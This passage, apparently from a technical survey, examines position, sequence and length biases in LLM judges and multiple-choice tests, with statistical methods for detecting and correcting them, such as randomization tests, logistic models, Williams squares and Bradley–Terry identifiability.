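Suppose a model answers every question in a balanced set of orders. If it always picks the same option, its answers land equally often in each place. Only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven. Let $v$ be the share of such questions, and $g_r$ the share of their answers that land in place $r$. The share of all answers in place $r$ is then

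$$f_r = \frac{1-v}{k} + v\,g_r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_r - \frac1k = v\left(g_r - \frac1k\right).$$

With two options, $v$ is the swap inconsistency and $2f_1 - 1$ is the average position effect. With four options, the first place might get 28% of the answers instead of 25% because the model picks the first option every time on 4% of questions, or because it changes its answer on 60% of questions and picks the first place only slightly more often than chance on those (30%). Ok and colleagues recommend reporting both factors, along with accuracy.

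Accuracy also limits how large the imbalance can be. The correct option is in place $r$ in $1/k$ of the presentations, and any other answer in that place is a mistake. With accuracy $A$, therefore,

$$f_r \le \frac1k + (1-A).$$

A model that is right 98% of the time on four-option questions can't put more than 27% of its answers in any one position, even if it picks the first option every time it is unsure. This is a *ceiling effect*, where the model makes too few mistakes to reveal its preference for a position.

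In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four models for position effects on questions from five subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with the answer options in every possible order. The experiment took 24,000 calls, or 50 questions per subject if each model answered every question in all 24 orders. A position effect was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

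The upper limit is about what we should expect. With 1,200 answers per model and subject, suppose a model always picks the first option when it is wrong, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the correct option's other positions. An ordinary chi-squared test can then reach the 5% level only if accuracy is below about 96.5%. Tamba rightly describes a missing signal above the band as "not measurable, not unbiased". The strongest models are all above the band on the standard MMLU, so auditing them requires harder questions.

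The lower limit is more doubtful. Tamba thinks the load of processing the question overwhelms the signal when accuracy is low. But Ok and colleagues found that, across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, less accurate models changed their answers more often and spread them less evenly across the answer positions.

Recent commercial models also need a check for call noise. Ok and colleagues compared two calls in different orders with two calls in the same order:

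| Model | Answers differ, same order | Answers differ, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only for GPT-6 Luna did reordering change detectably more answers than simply asking again.

### What one shuffle can't separate

As with pairs, a single order isn't enough to tell whether the model chose an option for its content or its position. The system in *PageRecall* chose the last option on 22 of 50 questions. It may have favored the last position, or the most plausible options may have happened to be there.

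Asking a model again after one shuffle isn't enough to explain why an individual answer changed. The cause could be the option's new position, its new neighbours or random variation between calls. If the first order was the published one, the model may also have memorized it. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models did best on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, when the options were in their original order. It attributes this to position bias, but models that had seen the test during training could show the same pattern.

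Shuffling the options once per question can support a test across many questions, provided each question gets its own random draw. Under the sharp null, the chosen option lands in the last of four places with probability 1/4. The probability that this happens in at least 22 of 50 questions is 0.0026, or about 0.01 after correcting for the fact that any of the four places could have stood out.

### Rubric scales

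A *rubric* describes what each score means, and the judge grades a text by choosing one of the scores. Order could affect the grade of even a single text, because the scores are presented as a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on 2,816 grading tasks from four datasets. The study listed the scores in ten orders, the five cyclic shifts of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared twice in each place. Across these orders, a judge that ignored order would pick each place 20% of the time, whatever scores it gave.

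On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Giving them worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the position preference by about a third.

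Xu and colleagues then tested whether averaging scores over the ten balanced orders brought them closer to human ratings than averaging ten readings in the standard order. Two of the datasets had human ratings, which gave 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The balanced-order averages correlated detectably better with the human ratings in 8 of the 12, with correlation gains of 0.018 to 0.083, and detectably worse in none.

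They conclude that removing the bias helps only strongly biased judges. This makes some sense, because a judge with little preference for any position has little bias to correct. Even a large bias may not reduce the correlation if it raises every score by the same amount. But the results don't fully fit the conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, improved slightly on the summaries, while the clearly biased Gemma-3-12B didn't improve on a set of short stories.

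I suspect that part of the gain comes from averaging itself. At temperature zero, ten readings in the same order are nearly identical, so their average is usually a whole number, while averaging over ten different orders can produce finer distinctions. These distinctions can matter, as Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, although its position bias stayed about the same. A better control would average ten rewordings of the prompt with the scores in their standard order.

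Exact balance added little over random ordering. Ten random orders were statistically indistinguishable from the balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations. Just three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain. When Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers by their scores, switching from the standard order to the balanced ones changed the top candidate for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since whole-number scores often tie.

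When one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was detectable in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were about half a point above their average when engagement came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth.

### When the same question appears in many orders

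To test whether the judges favoured certain places on the scale, Xu and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed count $O_r$ in each place with the expected count $E_r$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_r \frac{(O_r - E_r)^2}{E_r}.$$

With five places, a test statistic above 9.49 is significant at the 5% level. The published effect sizes imply that the test counted all ten readings of each text as independent, giving 5,760 observations for 576 story ratings. This can make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is.

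If order has no effect and there is no call noise, each text contributes exactly two answers to each place, so $\chi^2$ is zero. With call noise, the statistic still varies less than the standard formula assumes, so the chi-squared test is too conservative as a test of the sharp null.

But suppose the judge always picks the same place for a given text, and that place varies randomly from text to text. No place is favoured on average, yet the ten readings of each text amount to one observation. The statistic is then ten times too large, and it exceeds 9.49 about 92% of the time.

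Results were significant for 19 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which is good evidence that order changed some scores. Dividing each statistic by ten, the worst case for repeated readings, leaves eight significant results, with at least one for every judge except GPT-OSS-120B. This is a rougher test of whether the judges favour certain positions on average, and it still doesn't account for some texts appearing once for each of several criteria.

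A better p-value for the sharp null comes from redrawing the orders within each question:

1. Record which option the judge chose in each call, not just its place.
2. Keep those choices fixed and randomly reassign the question's own orders among its calls. Do this separately for each question.
3. Work out where each choice would have been and recalculate the statistic over all questions.
4. Repeat many times and calculate the Monte Carlo p-value as before.

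Suppose a judge sees four options in the four cyclic orders and always picks the one listed first, so it chooses each option once. There are 24 ways to match the four choices to the four orders, and only one puts every choice first. The p-value for a preference for the first place is therefore 1/24 with one such question and 1/576 with two. A question where the judge chooses the same option in all four orders does not affect the p-value, because that option appears once in each place however we match the choices to the orders.

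This is a randomization test if the auditor randomly decided which call got which order. If the auditor randomized the orders another way, the simulation has to repeat that procedure instead.

To infer the average preference across similar questions, the auditor should treat each question's answers as one cluster. Ok and colleagues did this with a deliberately conservative test and still found that models used the positions unevenly in nearly two fifths of the model-benchmark combinations they tested.

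### Choosing a winner from several orders

Several methods try to improve a judge's choice by combining its verdicts across different orders. Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Found in the Middle*, repeatedly shuffle a list and ask a model to rank it, then calculate a central ranking from the results.

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method called PCFJudge. The judge scores four answers for factual reliability in seven orders, and a formula combines its scores, ranks and top choices. On 300 questions, GPT-5.4 picked the correct answer 86.00% of the time with one order and 91.33% with PCFJudge. The method corrected 21 wrong choices and made 5 correct ones wrong (p = 0.0025). Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 86.33% to 89.67%, but the evidence for that gain is weaker (p = 0.064).

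The headline figures combine three runs of seven orders, or 21 calls per question. The results from a single run make for a fairer comparison:

| Judge | One call | Seven calls, same order | Seven calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00% | 86.00% | 89.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33% | 86.67% | 88.00% |

Changing the order helped more than repeating the call, although for Claude the difference was only four questions. If each order gave GPT-5.4 an independent 86% chance of choosing correctly on every question, a majority of seven would be right about 99% of the time. A simple vote on its top choices scored only 89%, so most of its errors seem to persist when the order changes. Eight orders could be perfectly balanced, but the seven used here can't be, because four answers can't each come first equally often in seven orders.

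Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues at Spotify (2025) tried to make repeated judging cheaper in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*. They tested only pairs, with three unnamed models, five datasets and up to 12 calls in each order. On one dataset, a model chose consistently in 37% of pairs, leaned towards the first answer in 30% and leaned towards the second in 33%. Its average position effect was therefore close to zero, even though order affected most pairs.

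The method makes one call in each order and stops if the two verdicts agree. Otherwise, it keeps adding one call in each order until one answer has more votes. This works because, in at least 93% of pairs, the model gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. Suppose a model prefers answer A and also favours the first place. It always picks A when A comes first, but its verdict varies when A comes second, so a single vote for A in that second order is enough to decide the pair.

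The method matched the accuracy of 24 calls while using 81% fewer calls on average. It is a sensible way to pick winners, but an auditor who pools all the calls to measure position bias would give extra weight to the pairs most affected by order. Giving each pair equal weight, or using just the first call in each order, avoids this problem.

### Position or label?

In the rubric-scale experiments, each number moved with its description, so a preference for the last position wasn't a preference for the number 5. Multiple-choice experiments often keep the letters in order and move only the answers, which makes a preference for a letter indistinguishable from a preference for its position. Researchers disagree about which of the two models respond to.

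*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributed the bias mainly to the option letters. Shuffling the letters among the positions barely changed the bias, but removing them reduced it sharply. In one comparison, the standard deviation of accuracy across the options was 5.1 points with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Position effects varied irregularly between models and tasks. But removing the letters also changes the task, since the model must then answer with the text of an option.

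*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the evidence from shuffling inconclusive because the results varied widely. It replaced the answer letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled either the symbols or the answer texts. Bias remained and changed unpredictably, which suggests that both labels and positions matter.

Removing the letter labels from answer options can strengthen a position effect. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

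The test in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* that hid the question from the models also varied the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first and last options at these rates:

| Labels | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% |

The paper concludes that the bias is mainly positional, with a smaller effect from the labels. The stable rate for the first option suggests that the letter "A" doesn't cause the bias. But in all three versions, the first option also had the first label in a familiar sequence, so Sonnet might avoid the option with that label wherever it appears. Labeling the options in reverse order would distinguish these explanations.

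## Experiments in which a judge scores many items in one prompt

In a batch, position effects and sequence effects can occur together, and a fixed order can hide both. One version of the 21-item conversation in *AMEL* went from clearly positive items to ambiguous ones to clearly negative ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. *AMEL* attributes this to the model's own earlier answers, but a judge with no memory would show much the same rise because the items got worse. When positive and negative items were interleaved, the answers showed no detectable drift.

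### Thirty proposals in 200 random orders

Li and Ding avoided this problem by shuffling the proposals. They gave 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected each one in turn. All three judges received the same 200 orders, and each returned 6,000 verdicts.

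Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. The gap is 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9), and the other two judges showed similar patterns. Li and Ding say this suggests a sequence effect but doesn't prove one.

Some of the gap would appear even if order made no difference. Suppose a judge accepts the same 20 of the 30 proposals in every batch. After an acceptance, 19 of the other 29 proposals are ones it accepts, so it accepts the next one 65.5% of the time. After a rejection, the figure is 20 of 29, or 69.0%. The gap is 1/29, or 3.4 points, however many proposals the judge accepts. If the judge is stricter in some batches than in others, the gap shrinks, because an acceptance is then more likely to come from a batch where the judge is lenient. So 3.4 points is about the most that shuffling alone would produce,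 and the whole interval for Gemini lies above it, which is good evidence that the sequence effect is real.

A randomization test accounts for this. The auditor keeps each proposal's verdict in each batch fixed, repeatedly reshuffles the order of the 30 proposals within every batch, and recalculates the gap each time. The simulated gaps already include the 3.4 points, so the test flags the actual gap only if it is larger than shuffling alone would usually produce.

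Li and Ding made one random draw per batch, so the randomization unit is the batch, and they have 200 independent draws rather than one for each of the 6,000 verdicts. Moving one proposal changes the slots and predecessors of others, and each verdict may influence the next, so the potential outcome of a batch is its whole list of 30 verdicts under a given order. Verdicts within a batch may depend on each other in any way, as long as one batch doesn't affect another. Li and Ding therefore calculated the interval for Gemini by resampling whole batches.

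Treating the verdicts as independent can make the error bars too narrow. Suppose that in each batch the judge is equally likely to be strict, accepting each proposal with 60% probability, or lenient, accepting each with 80% probability. Over 200 batches, the overall acceptance rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the binomial formula for 6,000 verdicts gives 0.6.

### A formula for the next verdict

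Li and Ding's model has the same logistic curve as the formula for pairs in the first section. In its simplest form, the probability that the judge accepts an item is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\theta + \beta\,Y_{\text{prev}} + \gamma\,F + u).$$

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the item's quality, $\theta$.
2. Add $\beta$ if the judge has just accepted the previous item ($Y_{\text{prev}} = 1$).
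3. Add $\gamma$ if the item is the first in the batch ($F = 1$).
4. Add $u$, which is the same for the whole batch and varies randomly between batches. A positive $u$ means a lenient batch.
5. Convert the total to a probability with $\sigma$.

The total is the logarithm of the odds of acceptance (the *logit scale*). For Gemini, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both about −0.53. A proposal with $\theta = 1$ in an average batch has a 73% chance of acceptance after a rejection and a 62% chance after an acceptance or in the first slot. In a batch that is one standard deviation more lenient, the chance after a rejection rises from 73% to 84%.

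Claude gives the first item a large advantage. In the model fitted to Claude's verdicts, the first of six equally good items has a 91% chance of acceptance, the second has a 42% chance, and the rest have between 51% and 54%. The model for Gemini needs only the previous verdict, while those for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude use the previous three.

To check the models, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches of the same proposals and simulated 500 datasets from each fitted model. They compared how often the real and simulated judges followed a rejection with an acceptance, an acceptance with another acceptance, and so on, looking one, two and three verdicts back. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell inside the fitted models' 95% prediction intervals, and the other two were both for GPT-5.4-mini.

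The intervals were narrow, so this is a real success for the models. But the 36 frequencies are not independent tests, because the four for each distance must add up to one and a sequence switches from rejection to acceptance almost exactly as often as it switches back.

The model also includes an effect of earlier verdicts but none of the text of earlier items. Xie and Alanwar tested these influences separately in five small open-weight models by stopping a judge just before a verdict and editing what came before. Replacing the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers. Replacing the earlier items' text while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. If earlier text also affects the judges in the proposal experiment, $\beta$ probably includes some of the effect of following a good proposal as well as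 the effect of following an acceptance.

### Finding the best item

The usual way to rank the items is to shuffle every batch and compare how often the judge accepts each item. Li and Ding prove that this finds the item with the highest $\theta$, given enough batches, if the judge follows the simplest form of the model and the best item is far enough ahead. Its acceptance probability, averaged over random contexts, must exceed the runner-up's by more than

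$$\frac{|\beta|}{V\,(1-\tanh(|\beta|/4))^2},$$

where $V$ is the number of items in the batch. With 30 items this is 2.3 percentage points for Gemini's $\beta$ and 6.4 points for Claude's.

The condition is needed because no item can follow itself, so each item has a slightly different set of predecessors. If acceptances make the next acceptance less likely, this difference probably helps the best item, because it never follows the strongest item, which is itself. Li and Ding suggest this but don't prove it. The condition matters only if "best" means the highest $\theta$. If it means the highest acceptance rate over all possible orders, averaging finds the best item without assuming any model, as long as there isn't a tie.

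### What a Williams square adds

With few batches, an item may do well because it happened to come first more often. In six random orders of six items, a given item has a 33% chance of never coming first and a 26% chance of coming first at least twice, so some items shown to a judge like Claude can be much luckier than others. A Williams square removes these differences by putting each item in each position once and directly after each other item once.

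*Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) counts 24 possible Latin squares for four treatments, only 6 of them Williams squares. Wang, Wang and Gong state in *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials* that one Williams square is enough for an even number of treatments, but an odd number requires two. An auditor with five items would therefore need ten batches.

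Li and Ding simulated judges with the fitted values for Gemini and Claude, and measured how often the item with the highest acceptance rate was the best of six:

| Simulated judge | Batches | Random orders | Williams squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini | 12 | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Claude | 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% |
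| Claude | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% |

Accuracy barely rises with the number of batches because the simulation made the best item's lead smaller as that number increased. The squares improved selection by up to about 3 points for Claude and not at all for Gemini, whose acceptance rates hardly vary by slot. The gain should also be smaller in larger batches, since most of Claude's unevenness comes from the first slot. Fitting the model to randomly ordered batches improved selection about as much as the squares did.

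A square that balances only the immediate predecessor may not suit a judge whose verdicts depend on the previous three items. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) describes larger designs by Williams that balance any number of predecessors, as long as the predecessors' effects don't interact. These designs exist when the number of items is a prime or a power of a prime, so there is one for 7 items, which takes 42 batches, but none for 30.

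Williams squares also make error bars harder to calculate, because the auditor has to resample whole squares, and 150 batches of 30 items make only five squares. Fisher's test avoids this problem because it redraws the label assignments instead, and even one square of six items has 720 equally likely assignments.

### Comparing groups on a curved scale

People often want to compare two groups of items, such as the outputs of two models. Li and Ding show that the difference between the groups' average acceptance rates can be misleading, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

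Suppose there are two groups of two proposals each, leaving aside order and strictness for now. Group A's proposals have quality $\theta = 3$ and $\theta = -1$, and both of group B's have $\theta = 1$, so the average quality is 1 in both groups. The judge accepts A's proposals 95.3% and 26.9% of the time, an average of 61.1%, and accepts each of B's 73.1% of the time. B's average is 12 points higher because raising a proposal's $\theta$ from 1 to 3 adds only 22 points to its acceptance rate, while lowering it from 1 to −1 takes away 46.

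In general, let $\delta$ be the difference in average quality between the groups, and let $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ be the variances of quality within them. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the acceptance probability of an item of quality $\theta$, averaged over random contexts. As the number of batches grows, the difference in acceptance rates approaches roughly

$$\pi'(\bar\mu)\,\delta + \tfrac12\,\pi''(\bar\mu)\,(s_A^2 - s_B^2),$$

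where $\bar\mu$ is the midpoint of the two group averages. The first term is the difference in quality multiplied by the slope of the curve, which is at most 1/4. The second depends on how curved $\pi$ is and on how much more varied one group is than the other. More batches don't make it smaller.

Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, −0.5, but standard deviations of 1.27 in group A and 0.11 in group B. A test at the 5% level based on acceptance rates found a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The Wald test from the fitted model, which divides the estimated difference in $\theta$ by its standard error, found one in 3.8% to 5.5% of simulations. Williams squares didn't help, because balancing the order reduces random variation but doesn't make acceptance probability linear in quality.

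The fitted model can also give false positives when there are few batches. With 30 batches, a test that resampled batches and refitted the model gave false positives 18.2% of the time, about as often as the test on acceptance rates. With more batches, the rate fell to between 6.0% and 8.2%. When the groups were equally varied but differed in average quality, all the methods had similar power.

### Which difference is the right one?

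These results count as false positives only if the question is about average $\theta$. The simulated judge accepts group A more often, by about 3 percentage points according to a rough calculation from the rejection rates, so a test should find this difference more reliably as the data accumulate.

Estimating the difference in acceptance rates doesn't require a model. For batch $t$, let $c_t$ be group A's acceptance rate minus group B's. With $N$ independently shuffled batches, the estimate and its standard error are

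$$\hat\Delta = \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(c_t-\hat\Delta)^2}.$$

Li and Ding's supplement shows that $\hat\Delta$ is centred exactly on the difference in expected acceptance rates for any number of batches. That difference is an average over all possible orders of these items, judged together by this judge. The previous verdict, the first slot and the judge's strictness in that batch can influence $c_t$ in any way, because the formula uses only the variation between batches.

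Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, made a similar argument about experiments that assign people to a treatment. The random assignment justifies comparing the success rates of the two groups, but the logistic curve is an extra assumption that has to be justified some other way. Freedman asks why the curve should be logistic instead of *probit*, which is based on the normal distribution and has a similar S shape. The choice matters for our four proposals:

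| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate | 61.1% | 73.1% | −12.0 points |
| Log-odds of the average rate | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.55 |
| Average log-odds of the proposals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average on the probit scale | 0.53 | 0.62 | −0.09 |

All four rows describe the same acceptance rates. The groups have equal average quality on the logistic scale but not on the probit scale. Li and Ding's check on new batches doesn't show which curve is right, because each proposal has its own $\theta$, and a probit model could match the same acceptance rates with different values of $\theta$. The second and third rows also differ, because the log-odds of an average is not the average of the log-odds.

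Position effects have the same problem. Suppose half the items have $\theta = 2$ and half have $\theta = -2$, and the first slot adds 1 to the log-odds of each. The average acceptance rate rises from 50% to 61.1%, an increase in log-odds of only 0.45. An auditor who fits a logistic regression that omits quality will get 0.45 instead of 1, however many verdicts there are. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive formulas for this kind of error in clinical trials. Randomization makes the difference in average rates, 11.1 points here, unbiased even if the auditor ignores quality.

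Still, average log-odds has an advantage when judges differ in strictness. Suppose a stricter judge lowers the log-odds of all four proposals by 2. It accepts 38.9% of group A and 26.9% of group B, so A is now ahead by 12 percentage points instead of behind by 12. The difference in average log-odds is zero for both judges. If the model fits, this is a good reason to use the logit scale to compare underlying quality across judges, or to predict what a judge with a different threshold would do.

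A funder who uses the judge to decide which proposals go to a human panel needs the acceptance rates, because they determine how many proposals from each group reach the panel. Average log-odds can also give a lot of weight to differences that hardly affect decisions. Raising an acceptance rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. An item that the judge always accepts has no finite log-odds estimate, so Li and Ding add a prior distribution to make it finite.

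This makes their real example difficult to interpret. Two statistical methods had each found links between terms in statistics papers. The three judges decided whether each of 30 links, 15 from each method, was meaningful, in 160 shuffled batches. Positive numbers favour the newer method:

| Judge | Difference in acceptance rates | Difference in average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points ($p < 10^{-12}$) | +2.30 ($p < 10^{-12}$) |
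| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points ($p = 0.31$) | +1.16 ($p = 2\times10^{-12}$) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points ($p = 3\times10^{-12}$) | −0.18 ($p = 0.24$) |

Gemini accepted fewer of the newer method's links. Li and Ding call this result wrong because a human assessment had favoured that method, but whether Gemini should have accepted more is a question about the judge, not the estimator. The human assessment is also a weak standard because it comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the newer method, whose lead author was Li. Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 60% of the links, so the log-odds estimate for Gemini must depend heavily on the prior.

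### Shuffling items doesn't shuffle group labels

Both kinds of estimate describe only the items in the batches. Suppose each group has 15 proposals, whose acceptance probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the proposals are random samples from two larger collections, the difference between the sample averages has a standard error of 9 percentage points from this variation alone, and running more batches of the same proposals doesn't reduce it.

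The experiment randomized only the order of the proposals, not which group they belonged to. A test that keeps each proposal's acceptance rate and randomly reassigns the labels "A" and "B" is therefore what Zhang and Zhao call a quasi-randomization test. It relies on the proposals being interchangeable between groups, which may not hold because proposals written by two different models may differ in topic, length and many other ways.

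Even for random samples, permuting labels tests whether the two groups have the same distribution, not just the same average. As with the earlier tests on scores, the test can reject too often when the groups differ in both variance and size. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) warns that people may mistake these rejections for evidence of different averages.

If the evaluator wants a randomization test for the groups, they must assign the groups at random. For example, a coin flip for each question could decide which of two models writes the answer that goes into the batch. The evaluator can then redraw those flips to test the sharp null hypothesis that the choice of model changed no verdict, including the verdicts on neighbouring answers.

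### Scoring one item at a time

Shuffling the items and averaging the results can't show how the judge would have judged an item alone. Xie and Alanwar had five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. Assigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the items' keys, changed at most 8.4%. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, new batches changed about 3% to 4% of decisions.

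On the two harder tasks, the order of an item's neighbours accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed decisions, and the choice of neighbours for at most 14%. A majority vote over nine orders of the same batch left 52% to 60% of the changed decisions in place. A majority vote over fifteen random batches still disagreed with single-item judging on 8.4% to 17.8% of items.

The single-item verdicts weren't necessarily correct. When they disagreed with the majority verdict from fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task. An overall accuracy check wouldn't have revealed much of this, because batching barely changed how well the scores separated items that humans had labelled differently.

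Batching several criteria for the same answer can cause similar problems. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), putting all the criteria in one prompt reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a 3-billion-parameter judge more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list.

Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt for ambiguous tasks. This costs less than it used to, because some providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less for instructions they have already stored. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens per item, a separate prompt for each item costs the equivalent of 2,100 input tokens at the normal price, or 300 if the stored instructions are charged at a tenth of that price. A batch of 25 costs 180 per item without the discount.

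## Length and style bias, which shuffling the order does not reveal

Shuffling reveals position effects because it changes the order in which a judge sees the same two answers. It doesn't change their length, so if a judge prefers the longer answer in both orders, that answer may be better or the judge may favor long answers.

AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, had a length bias even though its judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's in random order. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

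### Two explanations for the same verdicts

The usual remedy starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a quality score $\theta$ and makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. Adding a length term, along with the first-slot preference $\beta$ from the logistic formula in the first section, gives

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \text{ when } a \text{ comes first}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \beta\big).$$

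Here $x$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $c$ is the judge's preference for length. Fitting this formula to many verdicts is meant to separate the effect of quality from that of length.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that it can't if every answer has its own free quality score:

1. Choose any number $\delta$.
2. Add $\delta$ to the quality of every long answer, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta + \delta x$.
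3. Reduce the length coefficient from $c$ to $c - \delta$.
4. For any pair, the quality difference has risen by $\delta(x_a - x_b)$ and the length term has fallen by the same amount. The total is unchanged, and so is the predicted probability of every verdict.

Take two long answers, A and B, and a short one, C:

| Length coefficient $c$ | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Best answer |
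|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | C |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | A |
| −1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | A |

All three rows imply that, apart from position effects, A beats each of B and C 62% of the time, and B and C split evenly. The verdicts can determine only the sum $\theta + cx$, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, and only up to a constant.

The position term does not have this problem because order varies within a pair. If $D$ is everything else in the formula, the total is $D + \beta$ when A comes first and $-D + \beta$ when B comes first. These totals add up to $2\beta$ whatever $D$ is, so no change in the quality scores can account for a position effect.

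### Why more comparisons don't help

Xu and colleagues checked this on real verdicts by trying a range of values for $c$, each time choosing the quality scores and position term that made the verdicts most probable. In 48 sets of answers judged by four open-weight models, the best fit was equally good for every value of $c$, with a difference of 0.0000 nats (units of log-likelihood). The proof implies this for any dataset, and the largest sets gave no more information about $c$ than the smallest, despite having 26 times as many comparisons.

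Software can still return an estimate of $c$, because it usually adds a *prior* that mildly favors coefficients near zero. With a weak prior on $c$, the estimate is close to the difference in average apparent quality between long and short answers. In the example above, the long answers average 1.25 and the short one has 1, so the estimate would be about 0.25. This treats the whole gap as bias, as if long answers were no better on average than short ones.

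AlpacaEval's correction avoids the exact problem because Dubois and colleagues gave each model a quality score and an adjustment for the difficulty of each question, instead of a separate score for every answer. A model's answers vary in length, so $c$ can be estimated. But if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression will count some of that quality as length bias. The correction did make the leaderboard harder to game, narrowing the range of win rates between the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model to 41.9%–51.6%.

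Leaderboards based on human votes use similar corrections. Arena.ai has adjusted its default ranking for style since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. The first slot won 49.94% of the votes, so there was no sign of an overall position effect. Yet adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The adjusted rankings didn't agree detectably better with outside tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues say they can't tell from the votes whether style sways voters or better models write clearer answers.

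### When correction helps and when it hurts

The assumption that length is unrelated to quality can still be useful if it is roughly true. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it began to make the ranking worse at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. With a strongly biased judge, correction could still help at a higher correlation. These figures don't give a practical threshold, because an auditor who knew the correlation would already know a good deal about the answers' quality. When the simulated judge had no bias, correction reduced the share of the best answers found from 86% to 79%.

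Correcting for length and style can help on one real test set and hurt on another. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately attractive. In one such subset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although it was the better one only 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, but it used some of those labels, so this doesn't show that a correction based on verdicts alone would work. On SummEval, a set of news summaries where longer ones tend to have higher human scores, a correction based on verdicts alone reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

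One safeguard is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, drawing the labels 100 times for each. With ten or more labels, the rule never applied the correction where length tracked quality. With only 60 sets, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 6%.

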